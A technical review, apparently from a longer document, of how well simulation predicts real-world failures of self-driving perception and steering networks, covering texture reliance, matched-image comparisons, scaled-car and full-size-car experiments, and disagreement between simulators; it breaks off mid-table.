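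In the suppression test, the vision transformer kept more of its accuracy without texture than either ResNet-50, but ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN, kept slightly more (92.5%). Training seems to matter at least as much as architecture. CLIP, which learned by matching images with their captions, came closest to the human results. It is an encoder, a network that turns images into features for other programs to use.

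Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of two large pretrained encoders, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. But versions with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to recognise both shape and texture better. So large encoders still use texture, but they seem to have other evidence they can use when it changes. The small networks common on scaled vehicles may have less of this other evidence. MobileNetV3, a network built for phones, kept the least accuracy of the networks in the table under all three changes.

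### Changing the image and keeping the scene

None of these classification tests replaces a rendered surface with a camera image of the same surface. Simulators allow a closer test because researchers can render a scene twice with every object in the same place.

*Neural Network Generalization* tested how camera settings affect a car detector. The researchers trained the detector on 3,000 simulated street images and tested it on others, changing one setting at a time. Average precision varied by about one point between repeated training runs. Changing the colour filter over the sensor had almost no effect, with every combination of training and test filters scoring between 78.6 and 79.5.

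The number of brightness levels mattered much more. With a monochrome sensor, detectors trained and tested at the same bit depth scored 78.6 at both 8 and 10 bits. A detector trained at 8 bits fell to 62.3 on 10-bit images, and one trained at 10 bits fell to 71.7 on 8-bit images. Detectors also did about equally well with a range of gamma curves when training and testing used the same one, but performed poorly when the exponents differed by more than 0.1. The shapes and positions of the cars were the same throughout, but a gamma curve changes overall brightness as well as the contrast of fine grain, so these losses are not due to texture alone.

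*Camera simulation for robot simulation* found much smaller effects from fine detail. The paper tested cone detectors on a simulated indoor course marked with cones, changing one part of the simulation at a time. Demosaicing, coarser sampling of edges and added noise made little difference. The noise had a standard deviation of about 2.5 grey levels, roughly five times the paper's estimate for the real images. Ignoring the distortion of the wide-angle lens changed the results much more, probably because it altered the shape of the cones.

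Noise, lens distortion and colour changes to street scenes from Grand Theft Auto V each shifted the performance of a network trained on the game by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only image translation, in which a learned model alters the game's images to look like camera images, had a large effect. The researchers attribute this partly to the new textures, but the translation also changed colours and lighting. Their results suggest that the appearance of whole surfaces matters more than camera noise, at least for these two tasks and for images reduced in size.

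Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, removed texture from training images. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, they covered every object with the same grey checkerboard. They also smoothed away the texture of real street images while keeping colours and outlines. They then tested how well networks trained on the altered images labelled every pixel of ordinary ones. Neither shape nor texture was clearly more useful, but shape and colour without texture gave surprisingly good results with both a CNN and a transformer. Networks trained on shape did better on small objects and at object borders.

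This result shows that a network can learn to label a street with little help from texture. The networks in this experiment had no texture to depend on during training, however, so a network trained on ordinary images may still rely on it. *DrivingGaussian++* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It reconstructs driving scenes from recordings, adds surface patterns such as cracks and manhole covers, and shows cases in which an object detector failed after the edit. It doesn't report a failure rate, so it is unclear how common such failures are.

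Experiments with robot arms go further and measure whether a task succeeds. The general-purpose control networks tested in *RoboLab* (2026) lost less than 5% of their performance across ten background textures and four table textures. In *Toward Visually Realistic Simulation* (2026), by contrast, removing the shiny highlights from a metal pot made a robot fail to put an aubergine in it, apparently because the network could no longer judge the pot's shape. Highlights show how a surface curves, whereas a table's pattern gives little information about where to move the arm. An inaccurate table texture in a simulator therefore probably matters less than inaccurate highlights on the object the robot has to handle.

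The *RoboLab* test also replaced one rendered surface with another, so it did not measure the change from rendered to real images. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that compared simulation with a real robot. Researchers rendered the same scene in four ways, from a detailed reconstruction to surfaces with no texture, and the simulated results agreed less well with the real ones as the surfaces lost texture.

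These experiments measured detection, pixel labels or the success of an arm movement, but not steering. A small change in a detector's features often leaves its answer the same, because the answer changes only when a score crosses a threshold. A steering network outputs an angle, which even a slight change in its features can shift. That could make it more sensitive to texture than a detector, although the vehicle may correct a small shift as it drives.

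### When everything changes at once

Many comparisons of real and synthetic images cannot separate texture from other differences. *Neural Network Generalization* also trained a detector on KITTI, which scored 89.5 on other KITTI images but only 25.4 on Berkeley DeepDrive, a set of American street images from many different cameras. Both collections contain real images, but their cameras, streets and weather differ. Their labels also differ, because KITTI leaves out cars less than 25 pixels high.

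A detector trained on the simulated streets scored 47.3 on Berkeley DeepDrive, better than one trained on real images from Cityscapes (42.3). A researcher who compared only the simulated and Berkeley DeepDrive images could easily have blamed the low score on rendering. It is similarly hard to attribute the small car's leaving the road in the larger room to texture, because much more than texture had changed.

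### New errors and hidden errors

An unfamiliar texture can cause errors in simulation that would not occur with a real camera, or errors in the real world that would not occur in simulation. Training the network on the altered images and testing it again is one way to tell whether unfamiliarity is the cause. Detectors trained on images with a given gamma curve did well on that curve, so the earlier losses came from the mismatch between training and test images, not from poorer images.

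The repainted ImageNet pictures give a rough measure of the same effect. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the correct category among its first five guesses for 92.9% of the original images but only 16.4% of the repainted ones. Training on repainted images raised the second figure to 79.0%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss. The remaining loss suggests that the repainted images are also harder to classify, because their texture no longer indicates the category.

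Images can also have flaws that training does not make up for. In *Neural Network Generalization*, an exposure method based on the brightest part of the scene left many cars too dark. Detectors scored between 69 and 71 on these images, even when they had trained on images exposed the same way, and between 77 and 79 with the other two exposure methods. Tests in a simulator that always chose a good exposure would therefore miss errors that a car using the poorer method would make on the road.

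Clean rendered surfaces can hide errors in a similar way. Suppose a network treats a response above 30 from the detail filter as a possible speck of paint or debris. On a perfectly smooth road, the response is always 0. If normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one grey level is added, the response exceeds 30 at about 200 points in an image of a million pixels. Later layers would discard most of these, since a real object usually triggers many neighbouring responses, but a few might occur next to each other by chance. Noise had little effect in the cone and street experiments, which suggests that these false responses rarely change an average score. However, a single false obstacle in thousands of frames could make a car brake and still barely affect that average.

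## Does a network make the same errors on matching simulated and real images?

To find out whether simulation exposes a network's errors, researchers can run the network offline on simulated and real images of similar roads and compare the results. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) tested two steering networks this way in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, and Ul Haq and colleagues added a third in their longer 2021 study.

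The three networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, came from a public competition held by Udacity, an online education company. They learned to steer from 33,808 frames of dashboard video, each labelled with the human driver's steering angle. A second video of 5,614 frames, just under five minutes long, served as the real test data. Each network contains a CNN. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image from one frame to the next. Chauffeur and Komanda add a recurrent network, which carries over information from earlier frames.

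### Matching roads by steering angle

The researchers had no simulated copy of the road in the Udacity video, so they looked for simulated roads that required similar steering. They noted the conditions in the video, such as sunny weather, and restricted PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, to those conditions. PreScan then generated 100 random scenarios and used the path of the road to calculate the correct steering angle for every frame.

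Next, the researchers slid each simulated sequence along the real video to find the stretch of equal length with the closest steering angles. They accepted the match if the average difference was at most 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. They take that scale to mean 25 degrees each way, which makes the limit 2.5 degrees. They found a match for 92 of the 100 scenarios.

For each pair, they calculated a network's mean absolute error on both sequences and called the results consistent if the two errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other.

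| Network | Mean error on the whole real video | Average difference between paired errors | Consistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.9° | 0.7° | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 1.4° | 2.0° | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 1.0° | 0.6° | 96.7% |

The 2019 version gave similar figures for Autumn (96.7%) and Chauffeur (68.5%). In all 31 of Chauffeur's inconsistent pairs, the error was larger on the simulated images. Ul Haq and colleagues conclude that simulated data are a "reliable alternative" to real data for testing these networks.

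### How much the tolerance allows

That conclusion rests on a lenient tolerance. Later in the study, the researchers treat an average error of 2.5 degrees or more as unacceptable. A network with an error of 1 degree on the real sequence and 3 degrees on the simulated one would count as consistent, even though only its simulated error is unacceptable by that standard. The tolerance is also large compared with the errors. Autumn's paired errors differed by 0.7 degrees on average, about four-fifths of its mean error on the real video.

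On 31 of the 92 sequences, Chauffeur's error was more than 2.5 degrees higher on the simulated version than on the real one. An error cannot be less than zero, so Chauffeur would have exceeded the 2.5-degree tolerance and failed an offline test on at least those 31 simulated sequences. It would probably have passed on most of their real counterparts, given its mean error of 1.4 degrees on the real video. False alarms are therefore possible on up to a third of the sequences, even though the average difference, 2.0 degrees, is below the tolerance. Ul Haq and colleagues cite that average to argue that false alarms are unlikely to be overwhelming.

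A network could even pass the consistency check without using the images at all. Suppose it always outputs "straight ahead". Its error on each frame is then simply the size of the correct angle. The matching procedure accepted only sequences whose correct angles differ by at most 0.1 on average, so the network's two mean errors cannot differ by more than that:

|MAE(sim) − MAE(real)| ≤ (1/n) × Σ |θⱼ(sim) − θⱼ(real)| ≤ 0.1

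This useless network would be consistent in all 92 pairs, more than any of the three real networks. Scores of 96% or 97% are therefore weak evidence that Autumn and Komanda respond to simulated images as they do to real ones.

Two sequences can also have the same mean error when the errors occur in different places. For example, a network might be 10 degrees off for ten frames in each of two matched 100-frame sequences and correct for the rest. Both means are then 1 degree. But if the errors come at the start of a bend in the real sequence and on a straight stretch in the simulated one, an engineer who studied the simulated errors would look for the wrong fault. The means can also be equal when the network is off to the left in one sequence and to the right in the other.

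The sample is also smaller than the count of 92 pairs suggests. An example pair in the 2021 study is at least 112 frames long. If the others are about as long, the pairs total more than 10,000 real frames, nearly twice as many as the video contains, so many must share stretches of road with other pairs. All of the real test frames come from one sunny drive.

### Texture as a possible cause

Ul Haq and colleagues suggest that Chauffeur may be overfitted to the texture of real images, while Autumn's optical flow step protects it from this. Overfitting means that a network learned details of its training images that do not carry over to others. The idea is plausible, since networks can come to depend on texture in training, but the researchers did not test it. Komanda's results also count against it, because Komanda did slightly better than Autumn on the simulated sequences even though the study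 describes no optical flow step in Komanda.

A simple test would be to render the same scenarios with smoother and rougher surfaces and check whether Chauffeur's error changes more than the other two networks' errors. The study's only test of appearance was to convert the Udacity video to greyscale. This changed the networks' outputs by no more than 0.006 degrees on average, so the researchers did not try to match colours in the simulator. Greyscale images still contain the grain of the asphalt, the camera noise and the blur, so this test did not measure the effect of texture.

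The matched sequences also differ in much more than texture, because the researchers matched them by steering angle alone. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023), a replication of the 2019 study, describes one pair of matched frames. The real road has a double yellow line on the left and a solid white line on the right, while the simulated road has a broken white line on the left and a shadow hiding the line on the right. If Chauffeur relied on the right-hand line, its error would rise on the simulated frame no matter how realistic the asphalt looked.

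Stocco and colleagues also point out that the original study's error distributions for real and simulated images differed significantly, with a large effect size, even though the average differences were small. In their own experiments, using image translation to make simulated frames look more like real ones made the two distributions statistically indistinguishable in many cases, which suggests that appearance had caused part of the difference. Image translation changes more than texture, though, so this result does not establish whether texture affected Chauffeur's errors.

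### Offline passes and online failures

The second half of the 2021 study compares offline with online testing, both in PreScan. The researchers generated 90 scenarios, this time including rain, snow and fog, and chose them so that every pair of settings occurred at least once. In the offline test, a network received images recorded along the correct path and failed if its mean error was 2.5 degrees or more. In the online test, it steered the simulated car and failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

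| Network | Passes both | Fails both | Passes offline, fails online | Fails offline, passes online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

Offline and online testing disagreed in 45.5% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63.3% for Chauffeur and 60.0% for Komanda. In all but two of these cases, the network passed offline and failed online. The two exceptions were close to both thresholds, and the researchers found that the car had stayed near the centre only because the road was short. Offline testing caught 47% of Autumn's online failures, 30% of Komanda's and 21% of Chauffeur's.

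Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the missed failures to errors that accumulate as the car drives. In one scenario, the network's error was below 1 degree on every recorded image, yet the car it steered ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. According to Ul Haq and colleagues, Codevilla and colleagues (2018) also found only a weak correlation between offline error and driving performance. The correlation was stronger when the test data included images from cameras turned 30 degrees to the left and right.

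The researchers then looked for conditions in which offline testing, which takes fewer resources, would be enough. They ran several hundred more scenarios and used an algorithm to extract rules from the results. No rule predicted agreement between offline and online results with more than 71% accuracy. The most reliable rule predicted that Autumn's offline and online results would differ on curved roads, as they did in about 95% of those scenarios.

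How often the tests disagree depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. In the 2019 version, which used 50 scenarios, the tests disagreed in 44% of them for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur. Chauffeur failed the offline test in 24 of those 50 scenarios but in only 15 of the later 90. Because results can vary this much for the same network and simulator, none of these percentages is a general estimate of how much offline testing misses.

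Both tests used simulated images, so their disagreement is not direct evidence of how the networks would drive a real car. All three networks were trained on real video recorded in sunshine, and each failed at least 80% of the online scenarios, which included weather absent from the training data. Some of those failures may be false alarms caused by the rendered images.

### The 2.5-degree threshold

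The offline threshold is meant to correspond to a drift of one metre. Ul Haq and colleagues assume a speed of 30 km/h (8.33 metres per second) and a driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react, during which the car travels 22.5 metres. A car that points 2.5 degrees off the road's direction over that distance drifts 22.5 × sin 2.5°, or about one metre.

But the networks output a steering angle, and a constant steering error makes a car drive in a circle, so its heading error keeps growing. The earlier example of a one-degree error relied on the bicycle model, which treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel. It gives the sideways drift y:

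R = L / tan δ

y = R × (1 − cos(s/R))

Here L is the wheelbase, δ is the steering error, R is the radius of the circle and s is the distance travelled. With a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and an error of 2.5 degrees, the radius is about 62 metres and the drift is about 4 metres. An error of 0.6 degrees is enough for a drift of one metre. All three networks had a mean error above 0.6 degrees on the real Udacity video.

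The unit of the Udacity angles is uncertain. Ul Haq and colleagues took the figure of 25 degrees from an earlier study and found no other information about the unit. If the numbers are instead steering-wheel angles in radians, 0.1 is 5.7 degrees. In a car that turns its front wheels by 1 degree for every 15 degrees of the steering wheel, that would produce a drift of about 0.6 metres. The same threshold therefore allows a drift of 0.6 to 4 metres, depending on the interpretation.

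If the 4-metre figure is more accurate, offline testing missed so many failures partly because the threshold was too high. The researchers say that halving it to 1.25 degrees does not change their conclusion, but 1.25 degrees is still twice the 0.6 degrees that the bicycle model gives for one metre. Most scenarios failed online, so the rate of disagreement is a poor guide here. An offline test that failed every scenario would disagree with the online results in only 16% to 20% of cases, far less often than the actual test did.

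### Errors just before a failure

Stocco and colleagues identified another problem with the comparison. The correct steering angles came from PreScan's autopilot, which has access to the layout of the road and takes a different path from the network. The researchers therefore measured the prediction errors on different images from those the network received as it left the lane.

Second, averaging over a whole scenario can hide a short series of large errors. For example, if the error in a 30-second run of 600 frames is 0.5 degrees for the first 570 frames and 12 degrees for the last 30, as the car leaves the road, the mean is about 1.1 degrees, well below the threshold.

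Stocco and colleagues therefore examined only the images in a window just before each failure. For each image, they found the most similar-looking labelled image in the training data and used its steering angle as the correct one. With these changes, offline and online results largely agreed, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car. In most image sequences that led to a failure, they could see the prediction errors accumulate. Their earlier paper, *Mind the Gap!*, had described offline testing as ineffective for networks that drive a car, because average error was a poor guide to performance in the field.

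The two findings are compatible. Large prediction errors often come before a failure, but engineers can identify the window to examine only after a failure has happened in a closed-loop run. If they have only recorded images, they do not know which window to examine, and the images may include no views from a drifting car. The method is therefore more useful for explaining failures than for replacing online tests.

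### Pairs of images that show the same scene

A fairer comparison needs simulated and real images of the same scene from the same position. KITTI and its synthetic copy, Virtual KITTI 2, provide such pairs. If the two images match exactly, the correct output y is the same for both, and it cancels out when one error is subtracted from the other:

(ŷ(sim) − y) − (ŷ(real) − y) = ŷ(sim) − ŷ(real)

When each real image has a matching simulated one, researchers can compare a steering network's errors on every frame without knowing the correct angle. For a detector, they can check each object separately. Suppose a detector misses 20 of 100 cars in the real images and 20 of the same 100 in the simulated ones, so its detection rate is 80% in both sets, whichever cars it misses. If it misses 18 of the same cars in both, the simulated errors predict the real ones well. If it misses only four of the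 same cars in both, the overlap is what chance alone would produce, and the simulated errors don't help predict which real cars it will miss.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tests 3D object detectors on simulated versions of real scenes. A digital twin supplies the layout of each scene, and a generative model makes the rendered view more realistic. Detectors trained on real images then process the generated frames, and the researchers score the results against the labels of the real frames. They chose this test because measures of image similarity do not show whether a detector responds to two images in the same way. Even if the overall scores on real and generated frames were similar, the detectors could have missed different objects in each.

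Even when a network's outputs on a real image and its synthetic counterpart match, they can depend on different parts of the image. *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 2,126 pairs of frames, each with one real frame from KITTI and one synthetic frame from Virtual KITTI 2. It tested a steering network trained on Udacity images and two parts of YOLOP, a network that marks the drivable road and the lane lines. For each image, an algorithm searched for a small change that would push the network's output towards a chosen value. A separate network divided the image into 19 classes, such as road, building and sky, and the researchers averaged the size of the change within each class. Comparing these 19 averages for the real and the synthetic image shows which parts of the scene became more or less important to the output.

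In the synthetic images, the steering output depended more on terrain, walls and sky, and less on traffic signs, trucks and buildings. Both parts of YOLOP also depended less on buildings. Such a shift could affect a test even if the outputs agreed on every available frame. A network that relies on the sky in simulation and on lane markings in camera images might produce the same outputs for both in clear weather but different outputs in cloudy weather.

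The evidence for the steering network is weak, however. In a check on 50 synthetic images, the search typically ended 0.40 from its target value, and the researchers regarded 0.08 as the limit for success. For both parts of YOLOP, it typically ended within 0.01 of the target. The changes found for the steering network may therefore not mark the regions that determine its output.

The method is also too coarse to detect a dependence on texture. It reduces each image to a grid of 16 by 16 cells, each covering about 12 by 4 pixels of the steering network's input. It could show that the road surface matters more in simulation, but not whether this is because of its grain, colour or outline.

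### Searching real recordings for a simulated failure

Most failures found in simulation have no paired real image. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching existing recordings for similar situations. An engineer describes the situation in Scenic, a programming language for traffic scenes. The description might specify a car 4 to 10 metres ahead and outside any junction. The algorithm turns this description into mathematical constraints and checks whether the labelled positions, headings and object types in each real image can satisfy them. The engineer can then run the perception network on the matching images to see whether it makes the same error.

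The researchers tested the search on 700 images from nuScenes and compared its results with the images that three people all agreed on.

| Situation | Matches, people | Matches, algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in a junction, facing the car or crossing its path | 42 | 58 |
| Two vehicles crossing a junction | 5 | 7 |
| Car driving against the traffic, with another vehicle within 10 metres | 0 | 2 |
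| Four vehicles on a two-lane road | 2 | 2 |
| Car cutting in from the right | 0 | 0 |

The algorithm found every image that the people had chosen and 20 more. Twelve of the extra images were correct matches that the people had missed. The other eight were wrong because of inaccurate labels, such as one that placed a pedestrian in the junction when the image showed the person on the pavement.

Kim and colleagues tested only the search for matching images and did not run a perception network on them, so the results do not show how many simulated errors recur in real images. The small number of matches for unusual situations would also limit such a test. If a network made no errors on the 50 correctly matched pedestrian images, its true error rate in that situation would probably be below 6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if the images are independent). For the two images of driving against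 the traffic, the same limit would be 78%. The search found no matches for the car cutting in, so a simulated error there would remain unconfirmed, though engineers would learn what kind of data to collect.

A matching real image may lack whatever caused the error in simulation. The nuScenes labels used in the experiment do not cover shadows, road wetness or road texture. If a detector misses a simulated pedestrian because the sun is low, the search may return 50 real pedestrians at midday. Detecting those pedestrians would not show that the simulated error was a false alarm.

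*Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (Kim, Shanker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to video, so that a description can include behaviour, such as a car changing lane to avoid a stationary one. The algorithm checks whether the labelled movements fit the description over a chosen number of consecutive frames. It was more accurate than the 2024 general-purpose models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and several orders of magnitude faster. The comparison covered just four situations, with five nuScenes videos for each, and again measured only how well the search worked.

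With video, testers can evaluate networks that predict other road users' movements or plan a route, as well as those that detect objects. Running a network on recordings is still offline testing, so it can confirm that a detector misses a pedestrian, but not that a car would leave its lane.

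## Do failures found in simulation recur on a physical vehicle?

A simulated failure recurs if a physical vehicle fails the same test. Checking this requires a vehicle, a track and a simulated copy of both. Most research on the sim-to-real gap (76% of the studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped) is about reducing the gap rather than counting such failures. One of the most detailed comparisons of failures is still *Mind the Gap!*, from 2021, which used small networks on a scaled car.

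### The Donkey Car experiment

Stocco and colleagues used a Donkey Car, an open-source electric model car with its own simulator. They built a digital twin of their indoor track from a high-resolution photograph and matched the simulated camera to the real one in field of view, height and frame rate. They tested three lane-keeping designs: Nvidia's DAVE-2, and Chauffeur and Epoch from the Udacity competition. In normal conditions, all three completed 50 laps without leaving the track, both in simulation and on the real track.

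The researchers altered the camera images while the car was driving to provoke failures. They used 19 corruptions, such as noise, motion blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths, which gave 285 settings across three designs. Another 36 settings used adversarial perturbations, patterns calculated to push the steering to one side. The car drove one simulated lap and one physical lap in each setting, for a total of 642 laps.

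The physical car had no sensor for its distance from the centre of the track. To estimate it, the researchers first trained CycleGAN, an image-translation network that learns from unpaired images, to make simulated images look like camera images. They then trained a second network to estimate the car's position from the translated images, using the positions the simulator had supplied, and applied it to real camera images. The second network's mean error was 2.34 centimetres with the car standing still at known positions, but it may have been larger with the car moving.

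In normal driving, the distributions of steering angles in simulation and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the distributions of the car's position on the track differed. The physical car followed a less smooth path, with sharper turns and more frequent corrections. Similar distributions of steering angles can produce different paths because a distribution does not capture the order of the commands or any delay before the wheels respond. Stocco and colleagues point out that comparing steering angles alone would have wrongly suggested that the simulator reproduced the car's behaviour well.

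The networks' predictions were also more uncertain on the physical car. The researchers measured uncertainty by running a network several times on the same image, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and calculating the variance of the steering angles. The increase was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch.

### How often the outcomes matched

Each lap received a severity score from 0 (no failure) to 15. A car that left the track and never came back scored higher than one that recovered, and an early failure scored higher than a late one. With corrupted images, the simulated and physical laps had equal scores in 165 of the 285 settings (58%). The physical lap was worse in 76 settings (27%) and the simulated lap in 44 (15%).

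In most of the settings in the two unequal groups, the car failed both in simulation and in reality, and only the place or type of failure differed. The lecture slides of Stocco (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, label these groups "real only" and "sim only", and the figures are easy to misread as counts of failures that occurred in only one environment.

*Mind the Gap!* lists passes and failures separately for the simulated and the physical car. It doesn't show both outcomes for each setting, but its results are enough to estimate how many settings had each combination. The networks passed 86 settings in simulation, and of these they passed 61 and failed 25 on the physical car. They passed 79 settings on the physical car in total, so they must have failed 18 of those in simulation. They failed the remaining 181 settings in both.

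| | Fails on the physical car | Passes on the physical car |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 181 | 18 (false alarms) |
| **Passes in simulation** | 25 (missed failures) | 61 |

The counts are approximate because the paper gives 88 simulated passes in one place and 86 in another. About 88% of the physical failures also occurred in simulation, and about 91% of the simulated failures recurred on the physical car. The two settings agreed on about 85% of tests. Chance agreement would be 59% if each car had failed as often as it did but the failures were unrelated.

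The physical car failed 72% of the tests. A simulated pass was much less reliable than a simulated failure, since the physical car failed 29% of the tests passed in simulation. Simulation found 71 of Epoch's 72 physical failures but only 50 of DAVE-2's 66. Epoch failed about four-fifths of the simulated tests, so it had few simulated passes that could prove wrong on the physical car. A better network would pass more simulated tests, so simulation would likely miss a larger share of its physical failures.

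Stocco and colleagues conclude that failures caused by corrupted images are more frequent and more severe in the real world. Their evidence is stronger for severity than for frequency. The physical car failed in 206 settings and the simulated one in 197, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the physical car left the track and did not recover in 191 settings, compared with 152 for the simulated car.

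The difference also depended on the type of corruption.

| Corruption | Settings | Failures in simulation | Failures on the physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 45 | 43 |
| Blur | 75 | 54 | 62 |
| Weather effects | 60 | 56 | 53 |
| Brightness, contrast and saturation | 45 | 27 | 38 |
| Compression and reduced resolution | 45 | 15 | 10 |

The largest increase came from changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. The light in the real room may already have varied, so these changes may have taken the images even further from the training data, but the experiment did not test this. Noise changes fine texture directly, yet it caused almost the same number of failures in both settings. Strong noise covers the texture of both rendered and camera images, so the original difference in texture could still have been harmful.

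The same effect may have raised the overall agreement. The researchers used software to add the corruptions on both the simulated and the physical car, so the two received the same artificial fog or blur on top of different images. If a corruption is strong enough to hide the lane markings, the car will probably fail however realistic the simulator is. Real fog would differ from simulated fog, which would add another source of disagreement.

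In about 104 of the 181 shared failures, both cars failed in the same fifth of the track and in the same way. Equal scores above zero indicate such a match, and 104 is the number left after subtracting the 61 shared passes from the 165 equal scores. These matches are consistent with a common fault, but two networks with different faults could also leave the track at the same difficult bend.

Adversarial perturbations had the opposite effect. Severity scores were higher in simulation in 16 of the 36 settings and equal in the other 20. The simulated cars failed in 32 settings and the physical cars in 22. For Chauffeur, none of the eight simulated failures recurred on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that noise and variation in real images disrupt the calculated pattern, whereas clean rendered images leave it intact. They recommend simulation alone for this kind of test because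 it produced false alarms but no missed failures. Results from 36 settings on one track are weak evidence for skipping physical tests of a road car.

### Separate networks for each setting

The experiment's main weakness is that the simulated and physical cars used separately trained networks. Each of the six networks learned from 30 laps in one setting and drove only in that setting, so the study does not show how the same trained network responds to both rendered and camera images.

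Engineers who test a network in a simulator before putting it in a car usually want to know whether the failures they find will recur in the car. A network trained on camera images might raise a false alarm by failing in simulation because rendered textures are unfamiliar. Stocco and colleagues largely avoided such failures by using a network trained on rendered images in the simulated car. Using a single network for both the simulated and physical cars might have produced more than 18 false alarms.

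Separate training could also have caused some of the disagreements. Even two networks with the same design and training data usually differ slightly, because training starts from random weights, so they may fail at different strengths of blur. The adversarial method also calculates each perturbation from the network's own training images, so the simulated and physical tests may have used different perturbations as well as different images. A fairer experiment would use one network throughout, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did in their 2025 comparison of four test arrangements.

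*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is an interview study covering several companies. One participant reported that networks can behave differently after engineers convert and optimise them for the vehicle's computer. A physical failure might therefore come from the conversion, and improving the simulator's images would not reveal it.

Each setting also had only one lap in simulation and one on the track. If a network fails a borderline test half the time, one simulated lap and one real lap will disagree half the time, even with a perfect simulator. Repeated laps would show how many of the 43 pass/fail disagreements were due to chance.

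### Choosing which simulated passes to repeat

Physical tests are slow, so Stocco and colleagues looked for a way to run fewer of them. Of the 86 settings that had passed in simulation, they selected 42 to run on the physical car because the network's uncertainty in simulation was above the median for all simulated runs. The other 44 (51%) could be skipped.

The selected runs included 21 of the 25 missed failures. The other four were among the skipped runs, and in each the car left the track and did not return. The paper reports this as a 5% loss because it divides four by all 86 settings. A safety engineer would probably care more about the share of severe failures missed, which was four of the 21 severe failures, or 19%.

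Selecting tests by uncertainty was still much better than selecting them at random, which would have missed about 13 of the 25 failures while skipping the same number of tests. Half of the selected runs failed, compared with one in 11 of those skipped. The method is therefore useful for deciding which physical tests to run first, but the skipped tests cannot be assumed safe. The researchers chose uncertainty after finding that the car's simulated position on the track did not work for selecting tests, so the result needs confirmation on new tests.

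### Repeating simulated tests with a full-size car

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated simulated tests on a track with a full-size Lincoln MKZ. The car used Apollo, an open-source driving system with separate modules for perception, prediction and planning. They built a digital twin of the track from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs.

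The researchers studied one situation, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates and continues. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping and how long the pause lasted. A test was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat on the track, where a motorised platform moved a pedestrian dummy.

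| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe tests nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs of the unsafe tests were unsafe on the track (62.5%), including one in which the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of the safe tests, 14 were safe (93.3%). If all 23 runs were independent, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight by chance less than 1% of the time. But the eight runs came from two tests of one situation, so the percentages are weak evidence about other kinds of traffic.

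Fremont and colleagues repeated both passed and failed simulation tests on a real car, and found a failure that simulation had missed. In one test, the simulated car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real car came within 1.94 metres in one of three runs. Even in a test chosen as clearly safe, the real car came within 2.79 metres in one run, just above the limit.

Results also varied greatly between runs of the same test. In the test that led to the collision, the smallest distance ranged from about 2 to 6 metres over four runs. Some of this variation arose because an operator had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. A single physical run could therefore have either confirmed or contradicted the simulated failure.

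The researchers replayed the recordings to find the likely causes of the six unsafe runs. Four were planning failures, in which Apollo switched between giving way to the pedestrian and overtaking. In a fifth, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The collision was the only perception failure, in which the system did not detect the dummy for at least a second. Of two unsafe runs of the same test, one was caused by perception and the other by planning. Similar outcomes are therefore weak evidence of the same fault, even on the same vehicle.

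The experiment also provides little evidence about image texture. Apollo's neural networks detected obstacles using data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, so a difference between rendered and real asphalt in the camera images would not have affected obstacle detection.

Such experiments are small partly because they take so much labour and time. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs. More recent work has moved to camera-based driving on full-size cars. Stocco describes tests on a Volkswagen Passat in which software alters the sensor data of both an end-to-end network and a modular system. His slides list road departures, collisions, oversteering and understeering among the failures, but give no failure rates and no simulation results for the same tests.

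### When two simulators disagree

Engineers without a physical vehicle can at least check whether a failure recurs in another simulator. If two simulators give different results for the same test, at least one must differ from reality.

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a simple scene with a straight road and one pedestrian. A search algorithm looked for dangerous tests in each simulator by varying the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. It produced 400 tests per simulator, all of which led to a collision or a near miss. The researchers counted a test as a violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian.

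| Tests found in | Violations there | Violations that recurred in the other simulator | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 53% |
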